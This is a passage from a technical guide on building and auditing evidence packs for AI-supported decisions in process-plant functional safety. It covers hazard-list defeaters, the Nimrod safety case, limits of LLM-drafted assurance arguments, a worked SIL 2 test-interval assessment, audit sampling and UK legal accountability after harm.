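| The team may have seen the assistant's list before finishing its own | Undercutting, against the use of E-07 | File times show that the team saved its list at 14:10 and first opened the assistant's at 15:00 | Answered |
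| The team and the assistant may have missed the same hazard | Undercutting, against the use of E-07 | The safety engineer has asked operators at another site for their own list | Open until 15 January |

An operator raised the first defeater, which shows why people outside the team should see the argument. His hazard brings the list to 29 entries, and the estimated number still missing is about one. The safety manager can reasonably let the engineers start writing specifications while the third defeater is open, because a hazard found at that stage would mean some rework. Once flammable liquid enters the tank, the same hazard could kill someone, so resolving the defeater becomes a condition for commissioning.

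Answered defeaters should stay in the pack. Otherwise the assessor can't tell whether the team resolved a doubt or never thought of it, and she will have to raise it again.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest common sources of doubt, such as an incomplete case, personal bias and tests that cover too little. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. In two workshops, they had outside experts look for defeaters in their templates. One engineer who hadn't worked on the hazard list could spend an afternoon arguing that revision 4 is unfit for use.

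The mathematics for combining all the doubts into a single figure, such as 95% confidence in the list, is very much a research topic, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. In many situations they expect a qualitative judgement that a defeater no longer matters. The engineers should write out that judgement and put a name beside it.

### Arranging the evidence by phase, argument or decision

Annex A of IEC 61508-1 gives an example structure that sorts documents by lifecycle phase. The contents list in CEI (2011), the Italian edition of the 2010 text, marks the annex as informative, so a company may use another arrangement. The 2025 draft of the third edition keeps the annex informative, with separate example tables for the overall, system and software lifecycles.

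The draft also mentions a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity. A note to clause 4 describes this as arguments, supported by evidence, that the product or plant meets all the relevant requirements of the standard. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes templates for demonstrating and assessing conformity with Part 3, which covers software. These will be useful to a company that needs a certificate, but the tank's hazard list could meet every documentation clause and still lack a hazard.

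| Arrangement | What it makes easy | What it makes hard | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lifecycle phase | Checking that every phase has its documents; handing work to the next team | Seeing why one decision was sound, since its evidence may lie in five phases | Routine engineering and audits of a whole project |
| By argument | Seeing how the evidence supports a claim about the whole system, and where it doesn't | Finding what people knew on a given date, because the argument keeps changing | New designs, high SILs, or a regulator who asks for a safety case |
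| By single decision | Reconstructing one decision and finding the person who made it | Seeing how decisions affect each other, such as three bypasses that overlap | AI-supported decisions, changes and operating decisions |

A plant can use all three structures without duplicating documents. Documents stay in the archive by phase, each important decision has a pack that points to them, and a safety case for the whole plant, if there is one, cites the packs. Somebody must then watch for connections between packs. For example, if the safety case assumes yearly valve tests and a later pack supports testing every two years, the plant should reopen the safety case's argument.

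A full pack suits the bypass procedure but not each bypass, because the procedure supports hundreds of later decisions.

### Seven types of evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in safety cases for AI products into seven types. Most of these types can also be used for engineering decisions made with AI support, but the evidence then usually concerns the plant or the reviewers rather than the model.

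| Type | Example for an AI product | Example for the hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Test results for the model | Share of planted errors that the reviewers found |
| Comparative | Results against an older system | The assistant's list against the team's |
| Expert-driven | Specialists' assessment of the model's behaviour | Engineers' review of each hazard |
| Operational or field data | Incidents from live use | High-level alarms at the plant; errors in earlier AI drafts |
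| Formal methods | Proof about part of the software | Proof that the worksheet checker rejects incomplete tables |
| Model-based | Simulated use | Simulation of how fast the tank fills |
| Mechanistic | Study of what happens inside the model | Rarely available |

Mechanistic evidence mainly concerns AI products. A plant that buys an assistant usually can't examine the model, and the assistant's own explanation is no substitute. The plant can do without this evidence if people check the hazard list itself.

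Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare an AI system with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Showing that the AI system is no worse than its predecessor is then weak evidence that either is safe. Similarly, a list that matches last year's list for a similar tank may repeat last year's omissions.

Test results for the assistant should expire on a set date or when the supplier updates the model. The site inspection remains valid until someone changes the tank.

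None of the seven types clearly covers a manager's recorded approval or the appointment of a reviewer, which Tan calls organisational evidence. A pack needs both, so its index should have an eighth type for them. The types can overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend, so an engineer shouldn't spend long deciding whether an expert's simulation is expert-driven or model-based.

### The Nimrod safety case

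A safety case can look complete and still miss a fatal hazard. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking or overflowing fuel reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The aircraft's safety case was completed about eighteen months before the fire. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

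Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the report's executive summary. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", though these groups overlap and the percentages can't be added. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft, H73, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems nevertheless gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its procedures and apologised for them.

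Some of the errors were simple factual ones. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several:

- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire broke out, but that area had none.
- It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. Maintenance data recorded 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006.

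Anyone could have found these errors by looking in the compartment, asking a crew member or counting entries in a log. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for thirty years was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already knew. Few of the engineers and operators at the aircraft's base knew the safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This is a judgement about what people would have done with better information, but it is well supported because the safety case had singled out the right hazard and nobody finished assessing it. The accident shows that a safety case can be long, well funded and signed by an independent adviser even when the work hasn't been done, though a single accident can't show how often safety cases fail.

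Above all, the first page of the evidence pack should show how many hazards are open and how many are unclassified. A manager who reads "40% open, 30% unclassified" has to decide whether to sign anyway, and an investigator can later ask him why he did. The approver should also visit the equipment, or send someone, to check a few facts that the safety argument depends on. This check matters more when AI drafts the hazard list, because the AI's text isn't based on an inspection of the equipment and describes a sprinkler in the same confident style whether or not there is one.

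### Confirmation bias and paperwork

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, as one of two general weaknesses in safety cases. Safety cases tend to argue that equipment is safe instead of examining why it might not be, and Haddon-Cave called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". A GSN diagram can encourage this bias because its author starts with the conclusion at the top and then looks for support.

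The other weakness is paperwork. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote long documents to justify their invoices, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the content was right. A railway inspector had similarly told an earlier rail inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Diagrams don't solve the problem. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long, and he repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that complicated coloured charts make readers overconfident.

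Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them short, proportionate and easy to understand, and writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014).

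Since no system is absolutely safe, Kelly and his colleague John McDermid proposed that the argument should instead claim that "the risks are controlled" and show where more work is necessary. G1 is a claim of this kind for the tank, because it covers a specific use of the list and leaves room for an open defeater. Kelly also wants work on the argument to start early, while the result can still change the design. An engineer who starts after the company has bought the valve will be under pressure to explain why that valve is acceptable.

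Defeaters address confirmation bias more directly, but they can become paperwork too. A team that must list five defeaters will find five it can easily answer. The Military Aviation Authority therefore stresses the need for someone with the skill to challenge the case, a skill it notes organisations often overlook. It seems best for someone outside the team to write at least some of the defeaters, and to be suspicious of a pack in which every defeater has a satisfactory answer.

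These replies come mostly from experience and reasoning. They make it plausible that a short argument that includes real objections works better than a long one without any, but a company would have to test this on its own packs, for example by removing a piece of evidence and seeing whether reviewers notice.

### Whether AI may write the pack

Safety arguments take a lot of work. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argues that assurance cases, the wider term for such arguments, are often large, informal and error-prone, and that analysing them takes little effort with language models. A model could fill in the eight parts of a pack within minutes.

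In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman looked for evidence that these uses are effective. They found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating arguments into a formal language, with some works in more than one group. Only eight described a study of how well the idea worked, and they concluded that none of this work had demonstrated efficacy.

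Some studies asked a model questions about the notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in online manuals, so correct answers don't show that the model can construct a sound argument. Other studies compared a model's output with existing human-written work. In one, a model looked for defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. But the published examples predate the models' training, so a model may have reproduced them. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked most of the detail that a real safety argument requires.

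Similarity to an expert's document is a poor measure of quality. In the HAZOP study by Lee, Park and colleagues, the models' worksheets closely resembled an expert's even though most of the scenarios in them were invalid. A model may likewise produce the form of a safety argument much more reliably than its content. Researchers have also had models fill in argument templates and derive arguments from the text of a regulation, which makes it even easier to produce an argument that looks right.

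Graydon and Lehman describe a Google search about safety cases for PES, presumably programmable electronic systems. The AI summary took PES to mean personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. An engineer would spot that error immediately, but she would be less likely to notice a citation of E-07 for a claim that E-07 doesn't support.

Their main objection is that thinking is the hard part of making an argument, so automating the typing might save little money and could tempt people to skip the thinking. They list 14 open questions, including whether people would still notice contrary evidence and what certification would cost in total. They also want language models compared fairly with a printed checklist of common defeaters, which might help engineers just as much.

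Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes struggle that helps people produce a good case from struggle they have to overcome to produce one. Working out whether the two hazard lists were independent is the first kind. Copying 64-character hashes into a table is the second, and it teaches people nothing about the tank. Bloomfield expects that companies must justify using AI for now and may one day have to justify not using it.

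The distinction suggests a division of work for the pack:

| Task | Who or what should do it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, versions, hashes and links | Ordinary software, which does this without errors of judgement |
| Finding inconsistent names, dates or version numbers across the pack | AI may search; a person checks each finding |
| Suggesting further defeaters | AI may add to the list after people have written theirs |
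| Summarising the argument for the decision statement | AI may draft; the approver compares every sentence with the argument |
| Claims, justifications and known weaknesses | The engineers who have to defend them |
| Dissent | The person who objects, in his own words |
| Approval and conditions | The accountable person |

A missed suggestion does little damage in the third row, provided nobody assumes the model has found every defeater. An error in the fifth row could mislead every later reader. A company that has AI write the whole pack also repeats the mistake of the Nimrod project team, which Haddon-Cave accused of having "outsourced its thinking". The safety manager would then have to defend reasons that nobody at the plant had worked out.

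If the same model drafts both the hazard list and the argument for accepting it, one misunderstanding about the plant may affect both, and the argument will then appear to confirm the list. Part 5 should therefore state which text in the pack came from AI, as well as what AI contributed to the decision.

A company that wants to use AI drafts anyway can test them with little work. It takes an old pack, removes E-07 or replaces it with a comparison in which the two lists barely overlap, and has the tool write the argument again. A sound draft would leave G3 unsupported or report a serious doubt. If the tool still produces an argument that the list is complete, that argument didn't depend on the evidence, and the engineers should write it themselves.

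## Auditing a decision from its pack: a worked example

Someone who took no part in the decision should check the pack before the plant relies on it, whoever wrote it. Functional-safety standards require several kinds of check. Engineers often confuse them, but a wrong decision can pass one and fail another.

This example and its figures are invented. The high-level trip on a second tank at the same site has a single channel (one sensor, one logic unit and one valve) and must meet SIL 2. Technicians test it every March. An AI maintenance tool recommends testing it every 24 months instead of every 12, and the maintenance manager approves the change in November 2026.

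### Verification, audit and assessment

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) quotes the standard's definitions and explains how the activities differ.

| Activity | Question | For the 24-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the result of one piece of work meet the requirements for it? | A second engineer repeats the calculation and gets the same figure |
| Validation | Does the installed system meet its safety requirements specification? | Before start-up, engineers showed that the valve closes at the right level and fast enough |
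| Functional safety audit | Do the procedures fit the plan, do people follow them, and do they work? | An auditor confirms that the right manager approved the change in the right way |
| Functional safety assessment | Does the evidence show that the system achieves functional safety? | An assessor judges whether the trip still reduces the risk enough |

A wrong interval could pass both verification and audit. The second engineer may repeat the calculation with the same unsuitable failure rate, and the manager may follow the procedure perfectly. Of the three checks, only the assessment covers whether the trip is still good enough.

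Audit and assessment are both mandatory. An assessor has to check that audits took place and usually relies on their results.

IEC 61511 suggests five stages of assessment, with three before start-up, a fourth after some experience of operation and a fifth for modifications. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, gives every five years as an example for the fourth stage. If the manager extends the interval just after such an assessment, the plant could complete two 24-month cycles before anyone independent reviews the extension. The company should therefore assess the extension as a modification. The 61508 Association wants that assessment to start before work begins on site, which here means before the plant skips its first test.

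### How independent the assessor must be

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-1 grades the assessor's independence by SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* summarises the table:

| Highest SIL in the system | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
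| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) refers to two tables in the clause. One is based on the severity of the consequences, so the company should check which table applies to an operating decision. Intertek, which sells assessments, also reports that many companies discover late in a project that their assessor is already part of the project team and so lacks independence.

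According to IEC text in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, an "independent organisation" may be part of the same company if it is skilled and its management and other resources are separate from those of the main development. A small company, however, may have to hire an outsider even to serve as its independent person.

ISO 26262 calls its checks for road vehicles "confirmation measures". 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a translated article on the 2018 edition, describes three. A confirmation review examines one key document, such as the hazard analysis, an audit examines the process, and an assessment judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. On simple projects, a company can combine them. The standard has four levels of independence, and higher integrity levels demand stricter ones:

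- **I0:** the company should carry out the check, and if it does, someone other than the author does the work.
- **I1:** someone other than the author must carry out the check.
- **I2:** the checker must come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must come from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority to release the product.

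The plant should borrow the rule in I2 and choose an independent person from outside the maintenance department, especially while the AI tool is new. For a SIL 2 trip, a colleague of the reliability engineer might count as independent under IEC 61508. But if both report to the maintenance manager who approved the interval, the colleague could object only by telling his own boss that the approval was wrong.

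In IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, the new Annex B on independence has one table for verification, one for validation, and one for both audit and assessment. The second engineer who verifies a calculation by repeating it would therefore also need a minimum level of independence. A company planning its checks for 2027 should take the levels from the published text.

An independent assessor also needs competence and effort. The independent adviser who signed off the Nimrod safety case had not read the reports. The 61508 Association expects assessors to know auditing, functional safety and the type of work they are judging. The most serious faults tend to lie in areas that nobody has addressed, and an assessor who only ticks boxes will not find them.

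### A pack with only an output and a signature

Suppose first that the pack contains one page of AI output, signed by the manager. The page gives an interval of 24 months, an average probability of failure on demand of 0.00438, the SIL 2 limit of 0.01, and a green mark.

The assessor begins with the approval. From the manager's appointment letter she can confirm that he had the authority to change test intervals. Then she tries to reproduce the figure. With the usual formula, λT/2, and T at 24 months, or 17,520 hours, she can work backwards to λ, the rate of hidden failures (engineers call them "dangerous undetected"):

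λ = 2 × 0.00438 / 17,520 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is one failure in about 228 years, which is plausible for a single trip. But she can't tell whether the tool used this rate. It gives 0.00438 if the calculation ignores faults that the test misses. A rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ gives the same result if the calculation assumes that the test misses a tenth of the faults and that these remain for 15 years.

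She also can't find out where the rate came from or whether anyone checked it. The reliability engineer may remember, but the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, warns that verbal statements are not enough to show compliance with ISO 26262, and the same caution makes sense here. A justification he writes now may support the interval, but it can't show what the manager relied on in November.

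She finds that nobody has shown the 24-month interval to be adequate, though she can't say it is wrong. The test therefore stays in March 2027, and the engineer has to prepare a proper case if he still wants the longer interval.

### The full pack, from approval back to data

The second pack has the eight parts and a complete decision record. The assessor again starts with the approval and follows each statement to its source.

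| Entry | What she finds | What the engineer must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for approval | The manager accepted because the figure was less than half the limit | Does the specification ask for SIL 2 or for a particular probability? |
| Checks made | A second engineer repeated the calculation with the same inputs | Who checked the inputs? |
| Full output | The details include "test coverage 100% (default)" | Which faults does the test miss? |
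| Retrieved documents | The tool read the test procedure and the supplier's data sheet, but no plant failure reports | Why didn't it have them? |
| Input data | The rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ comes from the data sheet | What rate has the company itself observed? |
| System and configuration | The company plans to replace the sensor and valve after 15 years | Could a missed fault remain until then? |

The stored image of the summary page shows only the interval, the probability and the green mark. The manager therefore did not see the default of 100%, although he could have asked about it. The assessor should include this in her report because part of the remedy is a better screen.

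The engineer answers that the specification requires SIL 2 without giving a more exact figure, so the limit is 0.01. If the limit had been 0.005, as for the first tank, the AI's figure would have passed by a small margin, and either of the corrections below would have removed that margin.

Nobody checked the inputs. The company keeps its failure reports in a maintenance database that the tool can't access. The reports record six dangerous failures in about 8 million hours of operation of similar trips, including faults that the workshop found when it dismantled old equipment. That is a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 50% higher than the supplier's. Comparing the two rates is a standard part of the work, and the 61508 Association tells assessors to confirm that operations staff understand how to check observed failure rates against those in the design.

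To find out what the test covers, the assessor reads the procedure and asks a technician to describe the last test. The technician fed a false signal into the logic unit and watched the valve close. He did not raise the liquid to the sensor or measure whether the closed valve leaked. The engineer goes through the possible failures and estimates that the test finds 90% of them, weighted by failure rate. The rest could go undetected until the company replaces the equipment.

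### The corrected calculation

A fault that the test misses stays hidden for half of the 15 years on average, instead of half the test interval. With L for 15 years, or 131,400 hours, the formula becomes

0.9 × λ × T/2 + 0.1 × λ × L/2

This version is for a single channel. A two-channel trip would also need an allowance for faults that disable both channels. IEC (2010) gives a method for this in Part 6 of the standard.

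For a test every 24 months, the results are:

| | Supplier's rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Company's rate, 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Test finds every fault | 0.00438 | 0.00657 |
| Test finds 90% of faults | 0.00723 | 0.0108 |

Each correction alone leaves the trip within the limit of 0.01, so an engineer who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither affects the decision. Together they multiply the original figure by almost 2.5, which puts the trip over the limit.

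Whoever wants to test the trip less often has to show that it remains adequate. The engineer could reasonably object that 0.0108 is only 8% above the limit and that the data isn't that precise, since the 61508 Association says that functional safety can in practice distinguish risk reduction only in orders of magnitude. But given that uncertainty, the true figure could just as well be higher. The manager also approved the change because he mistakenly believed that the trip had a margin of more than half.

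With both corrections, a test every 18 months gives 0.00936 and a yearly test gives 0.00788. Halving the interval from 24 months to 12 does not halve the figure, because the missed faults contribute 0.0049 however often technicians repeat the same test. Lundteigen lists better tests and new equipment among the remedies for a trip that performs too poorly, and either would work here. A test that finds 95% of the faults would lower the 24-month figure to 0.0087. Replacing the equipment after 10 years instead of 15 would lower it to 0.0092.

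### The finding and the remaining margin

The assessor writes:

> The evidence does not support a 24-month test interval. The tool assumed a perfect test and used the supplier's failure rate. With the company's own rate and a test that finds 90% of faults, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.0108, which exceeds the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. The next test stays in March 2027. The reliability engineer must submit a new calculation before proposing a longer interval, and must find every other interval that the tool calculated with the same default.

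The last sentence may prevent more harm than the rest. An engineer could have made the same mistake in a spreadsheet, but the tool repeats its default for every trip. The company can search its records for the tool version and the setting if it stored them.

Keeping the yearly test is more sensible than moving to 18 months. The figure of 0.00936 leaves so little margin that about eight hours of unguarded bypass in each 18-month cycle would use it up, and the test itself takes the trip out of service.

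Even with yearly testing, the trip becomes less reliable as it ages, because faults that the test misses accumulate. The figure of 0.00788 is an average over 15 years. The average for a single year passes 0.01 in the twelfth year and reaches 0.0125 in the fifteenth. The assessor should therefore ask when the company installed the equipment. If it is already eleven years old, the 15-year average understates the current risk to the people working beside the tank.

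A single channel at SIL 2 also needs justification. Lundteigen describes one way to provide it, Route 2H, which requires failure rates from field experience and a calculation that allows for their uncertainty. An engineer can allow for it by using an upper limit at 90% confidence instead of the best estimate. For six failures in 8 million hours, that limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With yearly testing, the calculation then gives 0.0138, so the trip no longer meets SIL 2.

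More frequent testing wouldn't solve this. With a test every six months, the figure would still be 0.0112, because the faults the test misses contribute 0.0086 on their own. A yearly test that found 95% of faults would give 0.0098. The assessor therefore raises a second finding. The engineer has to establish which route the original design relied on and, if it was Route 2H, improve the test or the equipment. Until then, a year is only the best interval available, and the company should consider extra protection, such as a lower working level in the tank.

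### Sampling many decisions

A plant with 200 AI-supported decisions a year can't have each one assessed like this. According to Lundteigen, assessors normally spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard study, the SIL analysis and the specification, and then question people. Spot-checking leaves open how many decisions to check and which ones.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 decisions contain a serious error. If the assessor picks 20 at random, there is a 34% chance that she will miss all 10. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she needs to pick 51. Finding no serious errors in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there are none among the 200.

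She can use her time better by dividing the decisions into groups:

- **Check all:** decisions whose possible consequences call for a full record, whether or not anyone wrote one, and any that reduce protection, such as longer test intervals or higher trip limits.
- **Choose deliberately:** decisions with missing or incomplete records, the first decisions after a model update, approvals that took seconds, and cases in which someone objected.
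- **Pick at random:** a share of everything else, including decisions that look routine.

The report should keep the random group's results separate, because only they can be used to estimate the error rate across all decisions. If three of ten deliberately chosen decisions are wrong, this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions are.

The assessor should choose the sample herself and tell nobody in advance. She should draw it from a source other than the index of packs, because a decision without a pack would not appear there. For test intervals, she can compare this year's maintenance calendar with last year's and ask for the record behind each changed date.

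Sampling works well for errors that are scattered among the decisions. Errors from an AI tool often share a cause, such as the default of 100% coverage. Once the assessor finds one such error, a second example would add little, so she should stop sampling and have the company search for the rest. If the tool has calculated 30 intervals with that default, the company needs to recalculate all 30.

### Testing the controls themselves

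Checking past decisions doesn't show whether the safeguards around them work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) look at this problem for developers of the most advanced AI and separate audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the organisation's governance. An audit of the surrounding systems can test whether logging, access limits and monitoring work in live operation. The paper analyses options, doesn't measure results and isn't about functional safety, but the approach transfers easily to a plant.

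| Control | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Ask the tool for a recommendation and open the record | The prompt, a source or the model version is missing |
| Limits on authority | Try to approve a test interval from a technician's account | The software accepts the approval |
| Recorded reasons | Leave the reasons field empty, then enter a single full stop | The software accepts either |
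| Protection against changes | Alter one digit in a copy of a record and check its hash | The check reports no change |
| Reopening events | Enter a failed valve test | Nobody receives a request to review the interval |
| Archive | Ask for a decision from 18 months ago with everything it relied on | Staff can't produce it, or a link opens a newer document |

The assessor should run most of these tests in a training copy of the system, where a mistaken approval can't reach the plant. But the copy may have different settings from the live system, so she should at least test the logging and the archive on the live one. The company tests its reviewers with planted errors, so she only needs to see the results and how staff obtained them.

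Some controls need testing more often than others. Gomez and colleagues expect the results of a model audit to go out of date fastest, followed by those of an audit of the surrounding systems, and then those of a governance audit. A plant could test the tool's output after every model update, the controls in the table once a year, and the assignment of responsibilities whenever the organisation changes.

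The assessor also needs logs, incident records and interviews to see what people do, because procedures and organisation charts show only how the company intends to work. In the test-interval example, she could not have learned from the procedure alone that the reviewers never saw the default setting.

### Grading and closing findings

According to the 61508 Association, assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection at the end of an assessment. The 24-month interval gets a rejection. Qualified acceptance would suit the first tank's hazard list, which the engineers may use while one doubt remains. Each finding also needs a grade so people know what to do first.

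| Grade | Meaning | What happens next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The plant relies on protection that is inadequate or that nobody has shown to be adequate | Make the plant safe at once, then investigate | The assessor discovers the error in June 2027, after the plant has skipped the March test |
| Major | The evidence doesn't support the decision, but the plant doesn't rely on it yet | Correct it before the plant relies on it | She discovers the same error in December 2026 |
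| Minor | The record has a defect that doesn't affect the decision | Correct it by an agreed date | The record cites the right test procedure but the wrong page |

The grade depends on the current danger, not on how bad the mistake was or who made it. The second finding, about the single channel, is critical because the plant relies on the trip today, even though no AI tool was involved.

Each finding needs one named owner, a date and a description of the evidence that will close it. Lundteigen likewise expects the assessment report to name who will follow up. "Improve the calculation" is too vague to close. For the first finding, the assessor could ask for four items:

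1. the maintenance calendar with the test back in March 2027
2. a list of every interval that the tool calculated with 100% coverage, with a new calculation for each
3. proof that the tool no longer calculates an interval until someone has entered a coverage figure
4. a new summary page that displays the failure rate, its source and the coverage

The owner supplies the evidence, and the assessor decides whether it is enough. The assessor should open the calendar and try the tool herself, because an email saying "done" shows only that someone considers the work finished. On the Cambrian line, an assessor closed a serious observation based on a review of a design that later changed. The closing entry should therefore list each item the assessor examined and its version.

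The 61508 Association describes assessment as a joint effort and suggests being less critical and more helpful if the team becomes defensive. That is good advice about tone, but the assessor should not lower a grade to placate the team. If the engineer shows that the test finds 97% of faults, the 24-month figure falls to 0.0079 and the assessor should withdraw her objection to the interval. If he only thinks the finding is excessive, it stays open with his reasons recorded beside it, and the plant manager has to decide.

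The plant manager may accept the risk for a limited time, in writing and under her own name, but she can't change the assessor's conclusion. When the time runs out, the finding should return to her automatically. She should examine a second extension more closely than the first, because by then the plant has operated for months with a known weakness.

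## Holding people to account after harm

Suppose the plant manager accepts the risk of the 24-month interval on the second tank and later extends her acceptance. Nobody tests the trip in March 2027. In October the valve sticks, the tank overflows and a technician suffers serious burns. Several people will now ask for the evidence pack, for different purposes.

| Who asks | Main question | What they look for in the records |
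|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | How did this happen, and how can others prevent it? | The state of the valve, what the summary page displayed, which safeguards failed |
| Regulator | Did the company meet its duties, and is anyone still in danger? | Who reviewed the AI's output, and which other tanks have the same interval |
| Employer | Does the system need to change, or a person's behaviour? | Whether the manager followed the procedure, and whether anyone does in practice |
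| Criminal court | Can the prosecution prove every element of an offence? | What the accused person knew, decided and could have done |
| Civil court | Who has to pay compensation? | Departures from good practice, and their link to the injury |

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows what a regulator may ask about AI-drafted work. The firm, a drug maker in Michigan, had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and production records. FDA cited its failure to review these documents as a violation in its own right. When inspectors pointed out that the firm had not validated its process before distributing its drugs, it replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. FDA called this overreliance on AI. If the firm resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output.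 The letter is not a court ruling, and AI was only one of the problems it covers, alongside insects and missing laboratory tests.

### Investigation and prosecution

Safety investigators look for causes so that others can prevent further accidents. RAIB's reports, for example, do not establish blame or liability. RAIB could therefore publish a "probable" cause for the Cambrian line failure, whereas a criminal court in England convicts only if it is sure of guilt. US law goes further by barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident reports as evidence in claims for damages.

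At a British plant the two activities overlap, because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, both investigates and prosecutes. An HSE inspector can require the maintenance manager to answer questions. A court can't use those compelled answers against him, but it can use what he says in an interview under caution. He should find out which kind of interview it is, and take legal advice, before he answers.

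According to HSE's *Public interest stage*, the official who approves a prosecution must be satisfied with the evidence before weighing whether the public interest requires a trial. If nobody recorded what a manager knew, a case against the manager may fail at the evidence stage. The same missing record can damage the company's defence. The company has to protect its staff and the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

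In a civil claim in England and Wales, each side normally has to disclose documents that harm its own case as well as those that support it. Criminal prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. Legal privilege protects confidential legal advice and documents prepared mainly for litigation, but not ordinary engineering records, so the technician's lawyer would probably see the dissent and known weaknesses recorded in the pack.

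A company lawyer might respond by advising engineers to write down fewer doubts. That would make section 40 harder to satisfy, because the company would have no evidence that it considered the problem. Ryan and colleagues add that courts may measure conduct against industry standards, expert evidence and published guidance. Someone who can show that they followed good practice has a strong defence against a fault-based claim. There is little agreement on good practice for AI, so the record needs to contain the reasoning behind a decision as well as a reference to a standard.

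### When an employee or a manager can be prosecuted

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes it an offence to fail in the duties in sections 2 to 7. Sections 2 and 3 cover the employer's duties to its staff and to other people. Section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care for themselves and others at work and to cooperate with their employer on safety.

The maintenance manager could therefore face prosecution for approving the AI's recommendation carelessly. HSE's *Proceeding against employees HSWA s7* treats how far he could or should have foreseen the risk as an important factor. He could have asked what the tool assumed about the test, but his screen did not show this, and the danger was hardly obvious until the assessor's report.

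HSE normally acts against the employer alone if the employer appears primarily responsible. It considers action against the employee if the employer took all reasonably practicable steps. Inspectors should also ask whether staff actually followed the system of work that the employer claims was in force. If the procedure requires fifteen minutes of checks for each valve but the company expects thirty approvals an hour, the records would be evidence against the company. A manager has a weaker defence if the company's safeguards gave them enough time, the sources and a clear warning.

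Section 7 covers only people with a contract of employment. For a contractor, HSE would have to use other sections, such as section 36, which covers someone whose act or default causes another person's offence.

Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 37*, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is guilty as well as the company if the company's offence happened with their consent or connivance, or is attributable to their neglect. HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer* explains that consent requires knowledge of the material facts and a decision to carry on despite them. Neglect can involve facts the person did not know but ought to have known. Prosecutors must prove that the company committed an offence, but they need not prosecute the company.

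Authority matters more here than job title. In *R v Boal*, a fire-safety case, an appeal court set aside a bookshop manager's convictions because he was responsible only for day-to-day running. The court held that a similar provision was for people with the power to decide corporate policy and was "not meant to strike at underlings". By contrast, in *Armour v Skeen*, a regional council's director of roads was convicted because he had neglected to write the safety policy that the council required for his department.

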